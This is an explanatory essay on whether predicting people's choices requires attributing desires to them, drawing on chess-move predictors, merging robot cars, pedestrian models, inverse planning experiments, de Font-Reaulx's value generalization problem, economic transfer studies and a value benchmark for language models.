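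Looking ahead helps a good deal in predicting the moves of the very best players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely in each position and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's forecast using Stockfish's assessments of those moves. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Measured by the probability given to the move actually played, the forecast improved by about 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those between 2900 and 3000, and 22% above 3000. The improvement was especially large where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it.

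One would expect this if perfect rationality is a better assumption for stronger players. The top group has only 105 people, though. Carlson also reports gains of less than 1% for players rated between 2500 and 2800, but in that range he had Stockfish's assessments only for the slower games, a small fraction of the total. That figure therefore doesn't show whether engine calculations would help to predict somewhat weaker players.

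### What the better predictors have learned

Much of the success in predicting chess moves comes from assuming that the player wants to win. If Stockfish played with equal skill to lose, it would presumably match hardly any human moves. But the improvement from 46% to 52.9% in the 2020 study did not come from attributing any further desire to players. Maia was given only the board, the recent moves and the level of the players it had learned from.

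Maia seems to have learned partly how players of a given skill level play, since each version best predicts players at or slightly above the level it learned from. It also seems to have learned typical errors. All the programs predict good moves better than bad ones, but Maia predicts even serious blunders better than Leela does.

Including recent moves adds about 3 percentage points to Maia's accuracy. The gain may partly reflect habit, but recent moves may also reveal a plan. Someone who has spent three moves bringing pieces towards the enemy king will probably bring another. Someone who predicts people by attributing desires to them would call such a plan an instrumental desire. We can't tell from Maia's accuracy whether anything inside the network corresponds to that desire.

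Some of the engines' wrong predictions are also compatible with a rational player who knows their own limits. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) distinguishes the result expected under perfect play, which Stockfish estimates, from the result expected if people play on as they usually do, which a model like Maia estimates. A sharp attack may be winning under perfect play but losing for a club player who will go wrong two moves later. A player who knows this and wants to win has good reason to choose a quieter move. Predicting that choice requires a better estimate of the player's skill, but it doesn't require assuming any desire besides winning.

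Players of the same strength differ from one another. Carlson cites earlier work in which tuning Maia to one person raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, though it took at least 5,000 of that person's games. Some of the difference between players may be taste. A player who loves attacking might choose a risky sacrifice over a safe advantage, which one could describe as wanting an exciting game for its own sake. The tuned model doesn't distinguish such a taste from a habit.

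None of these studies gave a program information about players' deeper desires, so they don't directly test whether it would help. It would probably help little, because people who play for prize money, to impress a friend or to forget about work usually all want to win once the game starts. Their reasons for playing would matter more for predicting who will want a rematch.

The results count against the claim that a predictor has to attribute desires. The programs that most accurately predict ordinary players' moves have no built-in assumption about what players want. But they were trained on games in which most people were trying to win, and their predictions depend on that as much as Stockfish's do.

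### When the opponent doesn't want to win

Some players who seem to be exceptions still want to win. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded games with a minute or less per player, because people in such games often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves. But they still want to win, since running out of time loses the game. A predictor that uses only the board position and not the clock will get their moves wrong.

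Resigning is harder to explain this way, because a player who wants only to win has no reason to give up while the opponent might still blunder. Yet people regularly resign lost positions, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a mark of respect for the other player. Allie treats resignation as another possible move and learns from past games when people choose it. A desire-based predictor would have to add a second desire, such as not wanting to seem rude or waste time.

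The assumption that a player wants to win fails when a parent loses on purpose. Suppose Marta is playing her eight-year-old son. He leaves his queen where her bishop can take it, and she moves a pawn instead. Stockfish would have predicted the capture, and Maia probably would have too, because it was trained on games between players with ratings at stake.

When such a prediction fails, Dennett expects us to ask whether the person lacked some information or weighted their goals differently before we doubt their rationality. Marta may not have seen the queen, or she may care more about her son's enjoyment than about the game. A stranger might reasonably conclude, as Stich did about the boy with the lemonade, that she isn't good at this. We can't tell from one move which explanation is right, but we might from a dozen games. If Marta were simply a weak player, she would take some of her chances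 and sometimes win. Instead, she misses the chances that would win her the game but defends well whenever her son gets too far ahead.

Assuming that Marta wants to lose doesn't predict her moves either. A program built to lose as fast as possible would throw away its pieces, and the boy would soon notice. Marta wants him to win a game that he believes is real. To predict her moves, one has to know that and have some idea of what an eight-year-old can see on a chessboard. Whether she wants to encourage him or just get him to bed by eight makes little difference tonight, because a momentary want is enough to predict her next move.

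Her reason for losing starts to matter if he asks her to play properly. If she has been losing to keep him interested in chess, she will probably start trying, at least a little. If she only wants an early night, she may keep losing and hide it better. Someone with a record of their fifty earlier games could have predicted the fifty-first without knowing why she was losing, but none of those games was played after he asked.

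## A driver and a merging car: what assuming desires saves in data

Each version of Maia learned to predict chess moves from 12 million games. Most predictors have far fewer examples, and the situation they have to predict may never have come up before. If assuming desires can make up for missing data, it should help most in these cases. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, tested this with a robot car that has to merge in front of a human driver. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

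### Two trucks and a gap

The robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot can let the human pass and pull in behind, or pull into the left lane first, forcing the human to slow down. Going first earns the robot more points because it loses less time, but the robot will only try it if it predicts that the human will make room. Because the human is a computer program, the researchers knew exactly what goals it was programmed with.

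The study compared three learners. The desire-based learner assumes that the driver wants certain things, learns how much each matters to the driver, and works out how such a driver would respond to each path the robot might take. The black-box learner trains a neural network to predict the driver's next movements from the robot's plan and both cars' positions and recent movements. The third learner tries actions and repeats those that earn points, without predicting what the driver will do.

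The desire-based learner ascribes five desires to the driver:

- to avoid hitting the other car
- to keep to the middle of the lane
- to make progress along the road
- to avoid harsh acceleration and steering
- to stay on the road

A formula scores how well each desire is satisfied at any moment. The collision score, for example, is worst when the two cars' centres coincide and improves with distance. The learner multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The sum is a *reward function*, which formally represents desires by giving each outcome or action a number.

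The learner finds the weights by *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. It looks for weights that make the driver's recorded choices score higher than the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking loses a driver 4 metres of progress over two seconds but cuts a collision penalty from 0.9 to 0.1. If a metre of progress is worth one point, braking scores higher only when the weight on collisions is above 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. If the driver brakes, the weight is probably above 5, and if the driver accepts a slightly larger risk elsewhere, that choice sets an upper limit. A few such choices can narrow down five weights, whereas the black-box learner's network has more than 30,000 adjustable connections.

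These desires are shallow. Nearly everyone who drives has them, and they don't include where the driver is going or why.

### What each learner needed

The researchers first trained the desire-based and black-box learners on data from a driver alone on the road. Both made very similar predictions about ordinary driving, but they differed on what the driver would do if the robot cut in. The black-box learner's training data had no examples of the driver reacting to anything, so it predicted almost no reaction, and the robot waited. The desire-based learner's model of the driver already included some weight on avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down, and the robot merged in front without any interaction data.

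This head start came from the researchers' assumptions, because driving on an empty road doesn't show how much a driver minds hitting someone. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting weights had been different and the data had included no interaction, the desire-based learner would have done no better than the black box. It is safe to assume that drivers want to avoid collisions, but a designer who has to guess at less obvious desires could easily leave one out.

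Both learners then received recordings of the driver near a robot car that kept a constant speed. The desire-based learner improved, but the black box didn't, apparently because the driver's mild reactions to a passing car contained too little information about how the driver would react to a merge. Letting the black-box robot collect its own data didn't help either. It predicted that nobody would make room, so it never tried to merge in front and never recorded anyone making room.

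The black box succeeded only when the researchers added recordings of a robot already following the best plan for this driver. It then performed about as well as the desire-based learner, but it needed about ten times as much data. The third learner used several orders of magnitude more data and never performed nearly as well.

The tenfold saving therefore applies to a black box with unusually good data. With the ordinary recordings, none of the amounts of data the researchers tried was enough.

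### Drivers who break the assumptions

This first test favoured the desire-based learner, because the simulated driver had exactly the five desires and the planning method that the learner assumed. The driver even knew the robot's plan in advance. Swamy and colleagues therefore created eight altered drivers. A short-sighted one planned one step ahead instead of five. A panicking one drove slowly and stopped as soon as another car came within two car lengths behind. An aggressive one wanted to occupy the space in front of the robot, which reversed the desire to keep away from the robot.

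When trained on these altered drivers, the desire-based learner did better at first in every case. With enough data, the black box matched it in most cases but never surpassed it. This is surprising, since a learner with false assumptions should eventually do worse than one that can learn any pattern.

This happened because the researchers scored how well the robot drove, and wrong predictions sometimes made it drive better. The desire-based learner predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than they really did. The robot planned only a few moments ahead, and over that period merging was worthwhile only if the driver slowed as much as predicted. The mistake therefore led the robot to merge, which earned more points in the long run. In an earlier version of the experiment, the robot drove up behind the human to make them change lanes, but the researchers replaced that task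 because almost any prediction led to the right plan.

The result with the aggressive driver is poor evidence that ascribing desires improves *prediction*, because the robot earned more points by assuming the driver wanted almost the opposite of what the driver actually wanted.

Swamy and colleagues also trained both learners on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones without retraining. The desire-based learner generally transferred better, including to the short-sighted, panicking and aggressive drivers. Part of its advantage was again luck, because the short-sighted and panicking drivers were slower, which made it easier to merge in front of them. But the black box's predictions did get worse when the driver behaved in unfamiliar ways.

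The experiment covers one task and one set of hypothetical drivers. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box models will usually outperform desire-based learners once they have enough data of the right kind.

A robot can also check whether its assumptions fit a particular driver. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) makes the probability of each manoeuvre proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how closely the driver follows the assumed desires. Suppose braking, holding speed and accelerating have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The robot gives braking a probability of 95% at β = 3 and about 67% at β = 1, while at β = 0 all three are equally likely. If the driver keeps doing improbable things, the robot lowers its estimate of β and guards against more of what the car could physically do. In tests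 on recordings of real traffic, this system was less cautious than conventional safety monitors, which always prepare for the worst case.

### A zebra crossing in Leeds

Recent work on real people suggests that desires need to be combined with a good account of human limits. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) used recordings of 34 encounters between a pedestrian and a car at a zebra crossing in Leeds. The researchers chose the desires and most of the weights by hand. Each simulated road user gained 40 points for getting across, lost half a point per second, and lost 40 for a collision. The driver also lost 30 for failing to give way. The simulated road users learned by trial and error how to earn the most points, and the researchers compared their paths with the real ones.

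The black-box competitor was a network trained to copy the recorded movements.

| Model | Average error in position | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |
| Desires only | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Desires and limits of vision | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Desires and limits of movement | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Desires and both kinds of limit | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |

The model that assumed only desires was hardly better than the black box. Its simulated pedestrians faced no penalty for walking fast, so they hurried across and always went first. Adding noisy vision and realistic movement roughly halved the errors. In this field's terms, the reward function had to be paired with a better *planner*, the part of the model that represents how a person turns desires into actions.

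The "limits of movement" include a penalty for the effort of changing speed, though, and wanting to save effort is arguably a sixth desire. Wang and colleagues tested this penalty together with the other limits, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the improvement.

The comparison also disadvantages the black-box network, which had only 34 encounters to learn from. It was tested on the same recordings it learned from, which should have helped, but its small errors accumulated. Once a simulated car strayed from the recorded path, the network had no example to copy. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers held back a third of the data for testing.

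A single set of desires can also explain many kinds of behaviour. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) derives both changes of pace and retreats to the kerb from one objective, without a separate rule for each.

### Crashes that nobody wanted

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) models how drivers respond to emergencies. Its simulated driver has preferences much like the five in the merging experiment and picks the manoeuvre whose expected results best fit them. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match what people do when the car in front brakes suddenly or an oncoming car swerves into their lane.

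In one version of the swerve, most people in a driving simulator crashed. Nobody wanted to, so anyone predicting from their desires alone would have expected them to escape. The model crashed 82% of the time, because its estimate of where the other car would go was uncertain and it could evaluate only a limited number of manoeuvres. When it could evaluate ten times as many, it crashed 52% of the time. The researchers seem to have found limits that resemble people's, whereas weaker chess engines failed to reproduce the mistakes of weaker players.

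They then tested the model, without refitting it, on a new situation in which a car turns out of a side road without giving way. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of drivers in a Canadian simulator study. Like those drivers, the model usually avoided the car when it pulled out from a standstill and often hit it when it came round the corner without stopping.

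Schumann and colleagues also tested ADAPT, a predictor that learns from recorded traffic, on the swerving car, and it matched people's behavior poorly. The comparison favors their own model, because they had fitted it to that situation, while near-crashes are rare in the recordings that such predictors learn from. They acknowledge that learned predictors are remarkably accurate in routine driving.

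### When there is plenty of data

Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, might have enough driving data to make assumptions about desires unnecessary. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on 447,000 hours of driving. The predictors treat movements much as a language model treats words, without any built-in assumptions about desires. They improved steadily as the researchers increased model size, data and computation together. The study didn't test a predictor that assumes desires, so it doesn't show which approach would predict better with that much data.

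*GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on large collections of real traffic. Its predictor infers a reward for each square of a grid laid over the road, and uses likely routes through the grid to forecast where a car will go. On Argoverse, which has about 206,000 training examples, the best of its six guesses missed the car's position three seconds later by 1.17 metres on average, against 1.19 for the closest purely learned competitor in the comparison. On nuScenes, which has about 32,000 training examples and longer forecasts, the average error along the best of five predicted paths was 0.86 metres, against 1.02 for the runner-up.

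The gain was larger on the smaller collection, as one would expect if assumed rewards replace data. But an older predictor that also inferred rewards did worst of all those listed on nuScenes, with an error of 1.45 metres. *GoIRL* represents the road in much more detail, which may explain more of its success than the rewards do.

Pei and colleagues also edited recorded scenes to close part of the road. Their predictor had the car taking another route, while a purely learned one still had it driving through the closure. Pei and colleagues show only a few examples and don't report how often this happened.

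Assuming desires isn't the only way to make predictions transfer better. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a language model to help evolve simple rules for predicting how pedestrians move. The rules beat neural networks on a set of recordings that was new to both, although the method doesn't require a rule to mention what anyone wants. The simplicity of desire-based predictors may therefore explain some of their success in new situations.

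Some pedestrian predictors make very limited use of desire. They estimate a person's destination, which is usually something the person wants only at that moment, and then predict the path. *GUIDE-CoT* (2025) describes estimating the destination first as a way to make the predicted path considerably more accurate.

As in Marta's chess games with her son, the reasons behind a momentary want matter more when circumstances change. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, recommends copying past choices when new situations will resemble the old ones. Inferring rewards is more attractive when roads or destinations will change but the desire is expected to stay the same, though the predictor then has to identify the right desire. A driver who avoids the road past the school every morning may dislike the road itself or only the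 traffic at the school gates. Either dislike would explain the driver's route in term time, but only a dislike of the road itself would lead the driver to avoid it in August, when the school is closed.

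## A food truck and a flu shot: from observed choices to lasting values

To predict whether the driver will still avoid the school road in August, an observer must first work out why the driver avoids it now. People make inferences like this all the time, often from a few seconds of movement. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) models one such inference, involving a hungry student and three food trucks.

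The trucks sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, but the campus has only two parking spots for them, so at least one truck is always missing. When the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

People who watched an animation of this walk judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also judged that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. The Mexican truck never appears in the animation, so they could not have ranked Mexican food first just by assuming that people want whatever they walk towards.

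### Working backwards from a walk

Baker and colleagues' model reverses Dennett's recipe, using Bayes' rule to infer desires from actions instead of actions from desires. The rule multiplies the probability of each explanation before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. The explanation with the largest product is the most likely given the evidence.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, the observer starts by treating all six rankings of the three trucks as equally likely. The student thinks the far spot is as likely to hold the Mexican truck as the Lebanese one. He has a 10% chance of walking past the Korean truck if Korean food is his favourite, 60% if it is his second choice and 90% if it is his last. Once he has found the Lebanese truck, he has a 90% chance of turning back if he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, and a 10% chance if he doesn't.

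| Student's ranking | Walks past Korean | Turns back from Lebanese | Both | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Lebanese, Mexican, Korean | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 6% |

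The last column divides each product by their total, 0.96. The ranking that people favoured has risen from 17% to 56%.

The observer can now predict what the student will buy if the Korean and Mexican trucks are both in plain view the next day. The three rankings that put Mexican above Korean have a combined probability of 75%. If the student picks the food he prefers nine times out of ten, the chance that he buys Mexican is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. A predictor that used only his past purchases would predict Korean, the only food anyone has seen him buy.

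The full model infers the student's beliefs and desires together, and it includes a small penalty for every step he takes. It assumes that his desires stay the same throughout the walk, while his beliefs change when he sees what is behind the building.

### How closely the model matched people

Sixteen people watched 73 animated walks. After each one, they rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the outputs of their model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

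| Model | Ratings of desires | Ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that used only movement cues did not represent what the student was thinking. It matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, but it did worst on desires and had to be tuned separately for each task. In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for lunch and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. The full model's correlation with their answers was again 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the cue model, even though Baker and colleagues had given the cue model 48 adjustable weights.

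The high correlation for desires comes mostly from differences between types of walk. The 73 animations fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Within a type, the model's finer distinctions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings. Baker and colleagues also left out five walks that made no sense for a rational person, so the results don't show how observers interpret someone who behaves oddly.

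A bigger limitation is that the student was a triangle on a screen. The experiments measured whether the model's inferences matched observers' judgements, and couldn't check those judgements against a real person's choice of lunch. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan efficiently when they walk towards food, but that observers may expect the same rationality in areas where people lack it. The results therefore support Dennett's claim that people ordinarily understand one another by attributing beliefs and desires, though they don't show that this is the most accurate way to predict someone.

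### Fixed goals, changing goals and errands

The forecast about the student's next lunch assumes that he will still want Mexican food tomorrow. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports earlier experiments that tested, among other things, whether observers generally expect desires to last.

Baker and colleagues begin with a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be heading erratically for one place, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next goal. They built a model for each explanation. The first gives the walker one fixed goal, the second lets the goal change after any step, and the third allows a subgoal on the way to the final goal. They compared all three with a simple rule that the goal is whatever the walker last moved towards.

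Participants watched dots move through simple mazes, and the instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, people judged where an alien was heading partway through its journey. In the second, they saw a longer stretch of the journey and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, they watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted whether, from a new starting point, it would go straight to its goal or detour through a particular spot.

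| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goals | Subgoals | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

A model in which goals can change best matched how people interpreted a single journey. It fitted the first experiment best with a 25% chance of a change after each step, and the second with a 65% chance, so these goals are momentary wants at most.

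Predicting a new route gave the opposite result. If an alien's goal can change at any moment, an earlier detour is little help in predicting the next journey, so the model with changing goals predicted erratic behaviour. The model with subgoals, in which the alien wanted the same two things on every journey, matched people's predictions almost perfectly. An observer can use one journey to predict another only by assuming that something about the walker stays the same.

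However, a record of someone's usual route gives the same forecast as a desire would until something blocks the way, as with the car that stops at the wine shop every Friday. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) presented an earlier version of the model that could also predict what someone would do when the obstacles changed. Knowing the desire should help in such cases.

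People seem to treat a desire as lasting when the evidence suggests that it lasts. The experiments don't show that people generally prefer to attribute lasting desires. In a further analysis, Baker and colleagues found that the type of goal people attributed in each experiment was the one that best explained the movements they had seen.

### Breakfast at home or at the café

In these models, wanting something means wanting to reach a particular place. In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) point out that most desires aren't desires to reach a particular place. For example, Bob wants breakfast, and he can get it at home, at the local café or at a coffee shop further away. If the café is closed, only an observer who knows that he wants breakfast can predict what he will do next.

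The model builds complex desires out of simple ones using "and", "or" and "then". Suppose someone visits place A and then place C. If she wanted to visit A before C, she had to go in this order. If she wanted to visit both in any order, and both orders are equally short, she had a 50% chance of choosing this one. Her route supports the first desire twice as strongly as the second. If she takes the same route the next day, the two days together support it four times as strongly. People's judgements followed this pattern. Across 19 such scenarios, the model correlated at 0.92 with the ratings of 33 people, compared with 0.80 for a version that ignored how likely each desire was to produce the observed route.

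Even a rich description of one person's desires can leave out their relationships with other people. When Alice and Bob share several dishes at a restaurant, a standard model explains the sharing by each person's desire to taste several things. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds their relationship to the model as a feature of the situation that affects how difficult each action is, much as a wall affects how difficult a route is.

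### The scorpion in the bedroom

All these inferences start with something a person did, but people care about many things they never get a chance to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never found one there, so nobody could have learned this by watching him react to one.

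He calls this the *value generalization problem*. He uses "value" broadly, for anything a person wants or prefers, and defines how much someone values an outcome by how they would judge it if they encountered it. An observer can see only some of these judgements in a person's behaviour and has to predict the rest, including judgements about technologies that don't yet exist and disasters that haven't yet happened.

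Predicting people's values from a small sample of their choices would be easy if they cared about only one thing, such as pleasure. But de Font-Reaulx lists things people care about, such as fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech, a Liverpool goal, the survival of the tiger and a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and these have no obvious common measure. Many researchers conclude that human values are too messy to predict this way.

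De Font-Reaulx disagrees, because people predict one another's values easily. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin almost certainly cares about, such as his health. De Font-Reaulx argues that we can explain most desires the way we explain actions, by what the person hopes to achieve.

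His argument gives predictors a reason to look beneath the desires that people show. A predictor can't work out from a list of someone's past choices alone how that person would respond to a scorpion, but it may be able to if it knows what the choices were for.

### Miriam's flu shot

De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, whose desire for a flu vaccination is instrumental. She wants to avoid the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. He turns this into a formula for how much a person values an outcome *o*:

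V(*o*) = r(*o*) + Impact(*o*, *x*₁) + … + Impact(*o*, *x*ₙ)

Here r(*o*) is what the outcome is worth to the person in itself, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the other things it might affect. The impact on each is the expected value of how it turns out if *o* happens, minus the expected value if *o* doesn't. The probabilities are the person's own estimates, so they can be wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks she has a 10% chance of catching it without the vaccine and a 4% chance with it. The expected value is −10 without the vaccine and −4 with it, so the impact is +6. The injection itself is worth −1 because it hurts. If she goes to the clinic, she will certainly lose an hour's pay, which is worth −2. The total is −1 + 6 − 2 = 3, which is more than zero, so we should expect her to go.

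If Miriam learns that she is already immune, the vaccine no longer affects her chance of catching the flu. Her basic desires stay the same, but the +6 disappears and the total falls to −3, so we should now expect her to stay at work.

This is why de Font-Reaulx criticises the usual form of inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that inferred the weights in the merging experiment. When applied to Miriam's choice of the vaccine, such a method may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding to her in itself. It will then correctly predict that she will get vaccinated again next winter, but nothing in that reward would change the prediction if she became immune. The method also can't infer that she would rather not share an office with a coughing colleague. An ordinary utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, has the same limitation. It can represent that Miriam values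 both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second.

The same formula applies to the scorpion. If a scorpion in the room raises the cousin's chance of a sting from 0 to 20%, and a sting is worth −50 to him, the scorpion is worth −10. We can expect him to get out of bed and deal with it if he minds the trouble less than that. If the scorpion is in a locked glass case, the chance of a sting is close to zero, and he may leave it there until morning.

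The accuracy of a forecast like this depends on what the predictor knows about r(*o*). Brown, the collector in Stich's example who spends his holiday looking for a spider, might be delighted to find an unusual scorpion by his bed. A predictor who knew only that Brown wanted to avoid a sting would not expect this.

### When there are precedents

De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistical methods can solve the problem in some areas. Spotify can predict that a listener will like a band they have never heard, by comparing their listening with that of millions of other people. This doesn't require knowing why anyone likes the music. He expects such methods to fail when a judgement depends heavily on someone's personal circumstances, and when an outcome has no precedent.

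By that standard, the scorpion is a poor example. The cousin may never have encountered a scorpion, but many other people have, and a predictor with data on their reactions could use it to predict his, much as Spotify does for a listener. A language model trained on thousands of stories about snakes, spiders and scorpions in bedrooms would have even more evidence. It could predict the cousin's reaction without inferring what he values, although it might represent his values anyway.

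People may not work it out from his values either. On Stich's account, we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, so we might picture a scorpion in our own bedroom and notice that we dislike the idea. The experiments with aliens can't settle this because, as Baker and colleagues note, their models are compatible with both views. Observers could be using a theory of how people plan or running their own planning in reverse.

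A disaster unlike any before is a better example, because nobody's reaction to it is on record. De Font-Reaulx argues that we can still be confident that people would want to avoid it, since it would harm things they care about more fundamentally. This seems right, but we could know what people want and still not know whether a given person would flee or stay to look after relatives. His main worry is an AI powerful enough to bring about outcomes that nobody has experienced. Such an AI would need to know whether people want those outcomes, but a predictor of behaviour can often ignore them until one becomes a real possibility.

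### New gambles and new people

Economists have tested whether assumptions about what people want help predict their choices in new situations. For *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues used data on gambles from many groups of people. Each gamble had two possible outcomes, and the task was to predict its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed sum that a person considers as good as the gamble. Someone who considers a guaranteed $40 as good as a 50% chance of $100 has a certainty equivalent of $40.

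They compared two economic models with two black-box methods. The economic models assume that people value money in a regular way and weigh possible outcomes by their probability. One of them, cumulative prospect theory, also assumes that people can give some probabilities too much or too little weight.

When the training and test data came from the same group, the black boxes were slightly more accurate for most groups. Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on some groups and tested it on others. They divided each method's error by the lowest error any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group's data, so a score of 1 is about as good as possible and higher scores are worse. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of results, prospect theory scored between 1.02 and 2.62, while a black-box method called a random forest scored between 1.02 and 6.42.

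The black boxes predicted the choices of new people well, but were less accurate on new gambles. When Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same gambles, the ranges for all the methods were nearly identical, so the black boxes do not seem to have learned the quirks of particular groups. This fits de Font-Reaulx's argument, since assumptions about what people want helped when the choices were unfamiliar.

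*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review of such work, describes a similar result for conditional cash transfers, payments that families receive if they meet requirements such as sending their children to school. Models built on economic assumptions led to better policy advice in new settings than black-box methods. The review adds that more studies are needed to establish how widely this holds.

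The gambling study involves a very simple desire. Everyone wants more money, and the models differ in how they represent people's attitudes to risk. The new gambles were also much more like the old ones than a new kind of disaster is like any past event. So the study shows that assuming a lasting desire can help predict choices when situations change, but it gives no evidence that the desire has to be deep.

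### Where the reasons stop

De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume to show how one desire depends on another. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to keep his health. If you then ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he can give no further reason.

The chain ends at the desire for the absence of pain, which was already on Dennett's list. The same is true of the flu shot and the scorpion. Tracing someone's reasons leads from momentary and instrumental desires to lasting and basic ones, which improves prediction. But a basic desire needn't be a reflective value, since a dog presumably dislikes pain for its own sake too.

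Reflective values can still change what someone does about the flu. Some nasal flu vaccines contain gelatine from pigs. Suppose Miriam and a colleague are equally afraid of the flu and equally confident in the vaccine, but the colleague avoids pork for religious reasons and believes the rule covers medicines. If the clinic offers only the nasal vaccine, a predictor that considers only health and pain will predict that both women accept it. To predict the colleague's refusal, it needs information about her faith, or at least about her having turned down such products before.

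The formula can represent this, because the predictor can add a large negative number for taking something made from pork. But the predictor can't learn from the formula that the number belongs there. Concern for tigers raises the same difficulty. Someone in Leeds may care about the survival of tigers she will never see, even though their extinction would hardly affect her health or comfort. A predictor can explain this by giving tigers a value of their own or by tracing her concern to some other value, such as respect for nature. Either way, it needs a starting point that the desires of Hume's man don't supply. The more such starting points people have, the less de Font-Reaulx's structure helps solve his problem, because the predictor has to discover each one separately.

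Beliefs can also matter more than values of any kind. If Miriam's brother hates being ill as much as she does but thinks the vaccine is useless, he has no reason under the formula to get vaccinated. Someone who knew only how much they each valued their health would predict the same choice for both.

### When a value and a taste always coincide

Even when a value guides someone's choices, the choices may not reveal it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always picks doctors who take the time to explain the options. By coincidence, all of them are family doctors. An assistant that has learned what the patient cares about will recommend any doctor who explains the options well, while one that has learned the coincidence will recommend only family doctors.

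Ashkinaze and colleagues built a test for language models around this ambiguity. They distinguish deep values, which are principles such as justice and avoiding harm, from shallow preferences, which are matters of taste such as formal or informal language. They connect deep values with second-order desires. The test gives a model between 5 and 40 choices by an invented user. For example, the user might always pick avoiding harm in formal language over promoting justice in informal language. The test then swaps the styles, so the user must choose between avoiding harm in informal language and promoting justice in formal language.

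Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time on average, and all scored below half. Telling them to go by the deeper value raised the average to 33%. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told people which value a user held, they expected the matching choice in 91% of cases. This shows that people find it natural to predict from values. But unlike the models, these people didn't have to work out the value from past choices, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

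The low score also doesn't mean that the models predicted badly, because the user is fictional and both explanations fit every earlier choice perfectly. By Bayes' rule, such evidence leaves the relative probability of the two explanations unchanged, however much of it there is, and the models' scores were indeed almost the same after 5, 20 and 40 examples. The test shows which explanation the models favour when the evidence supports both equally. Ashkinaze and colleagues also acknowledge that deep values don't always guide choices.

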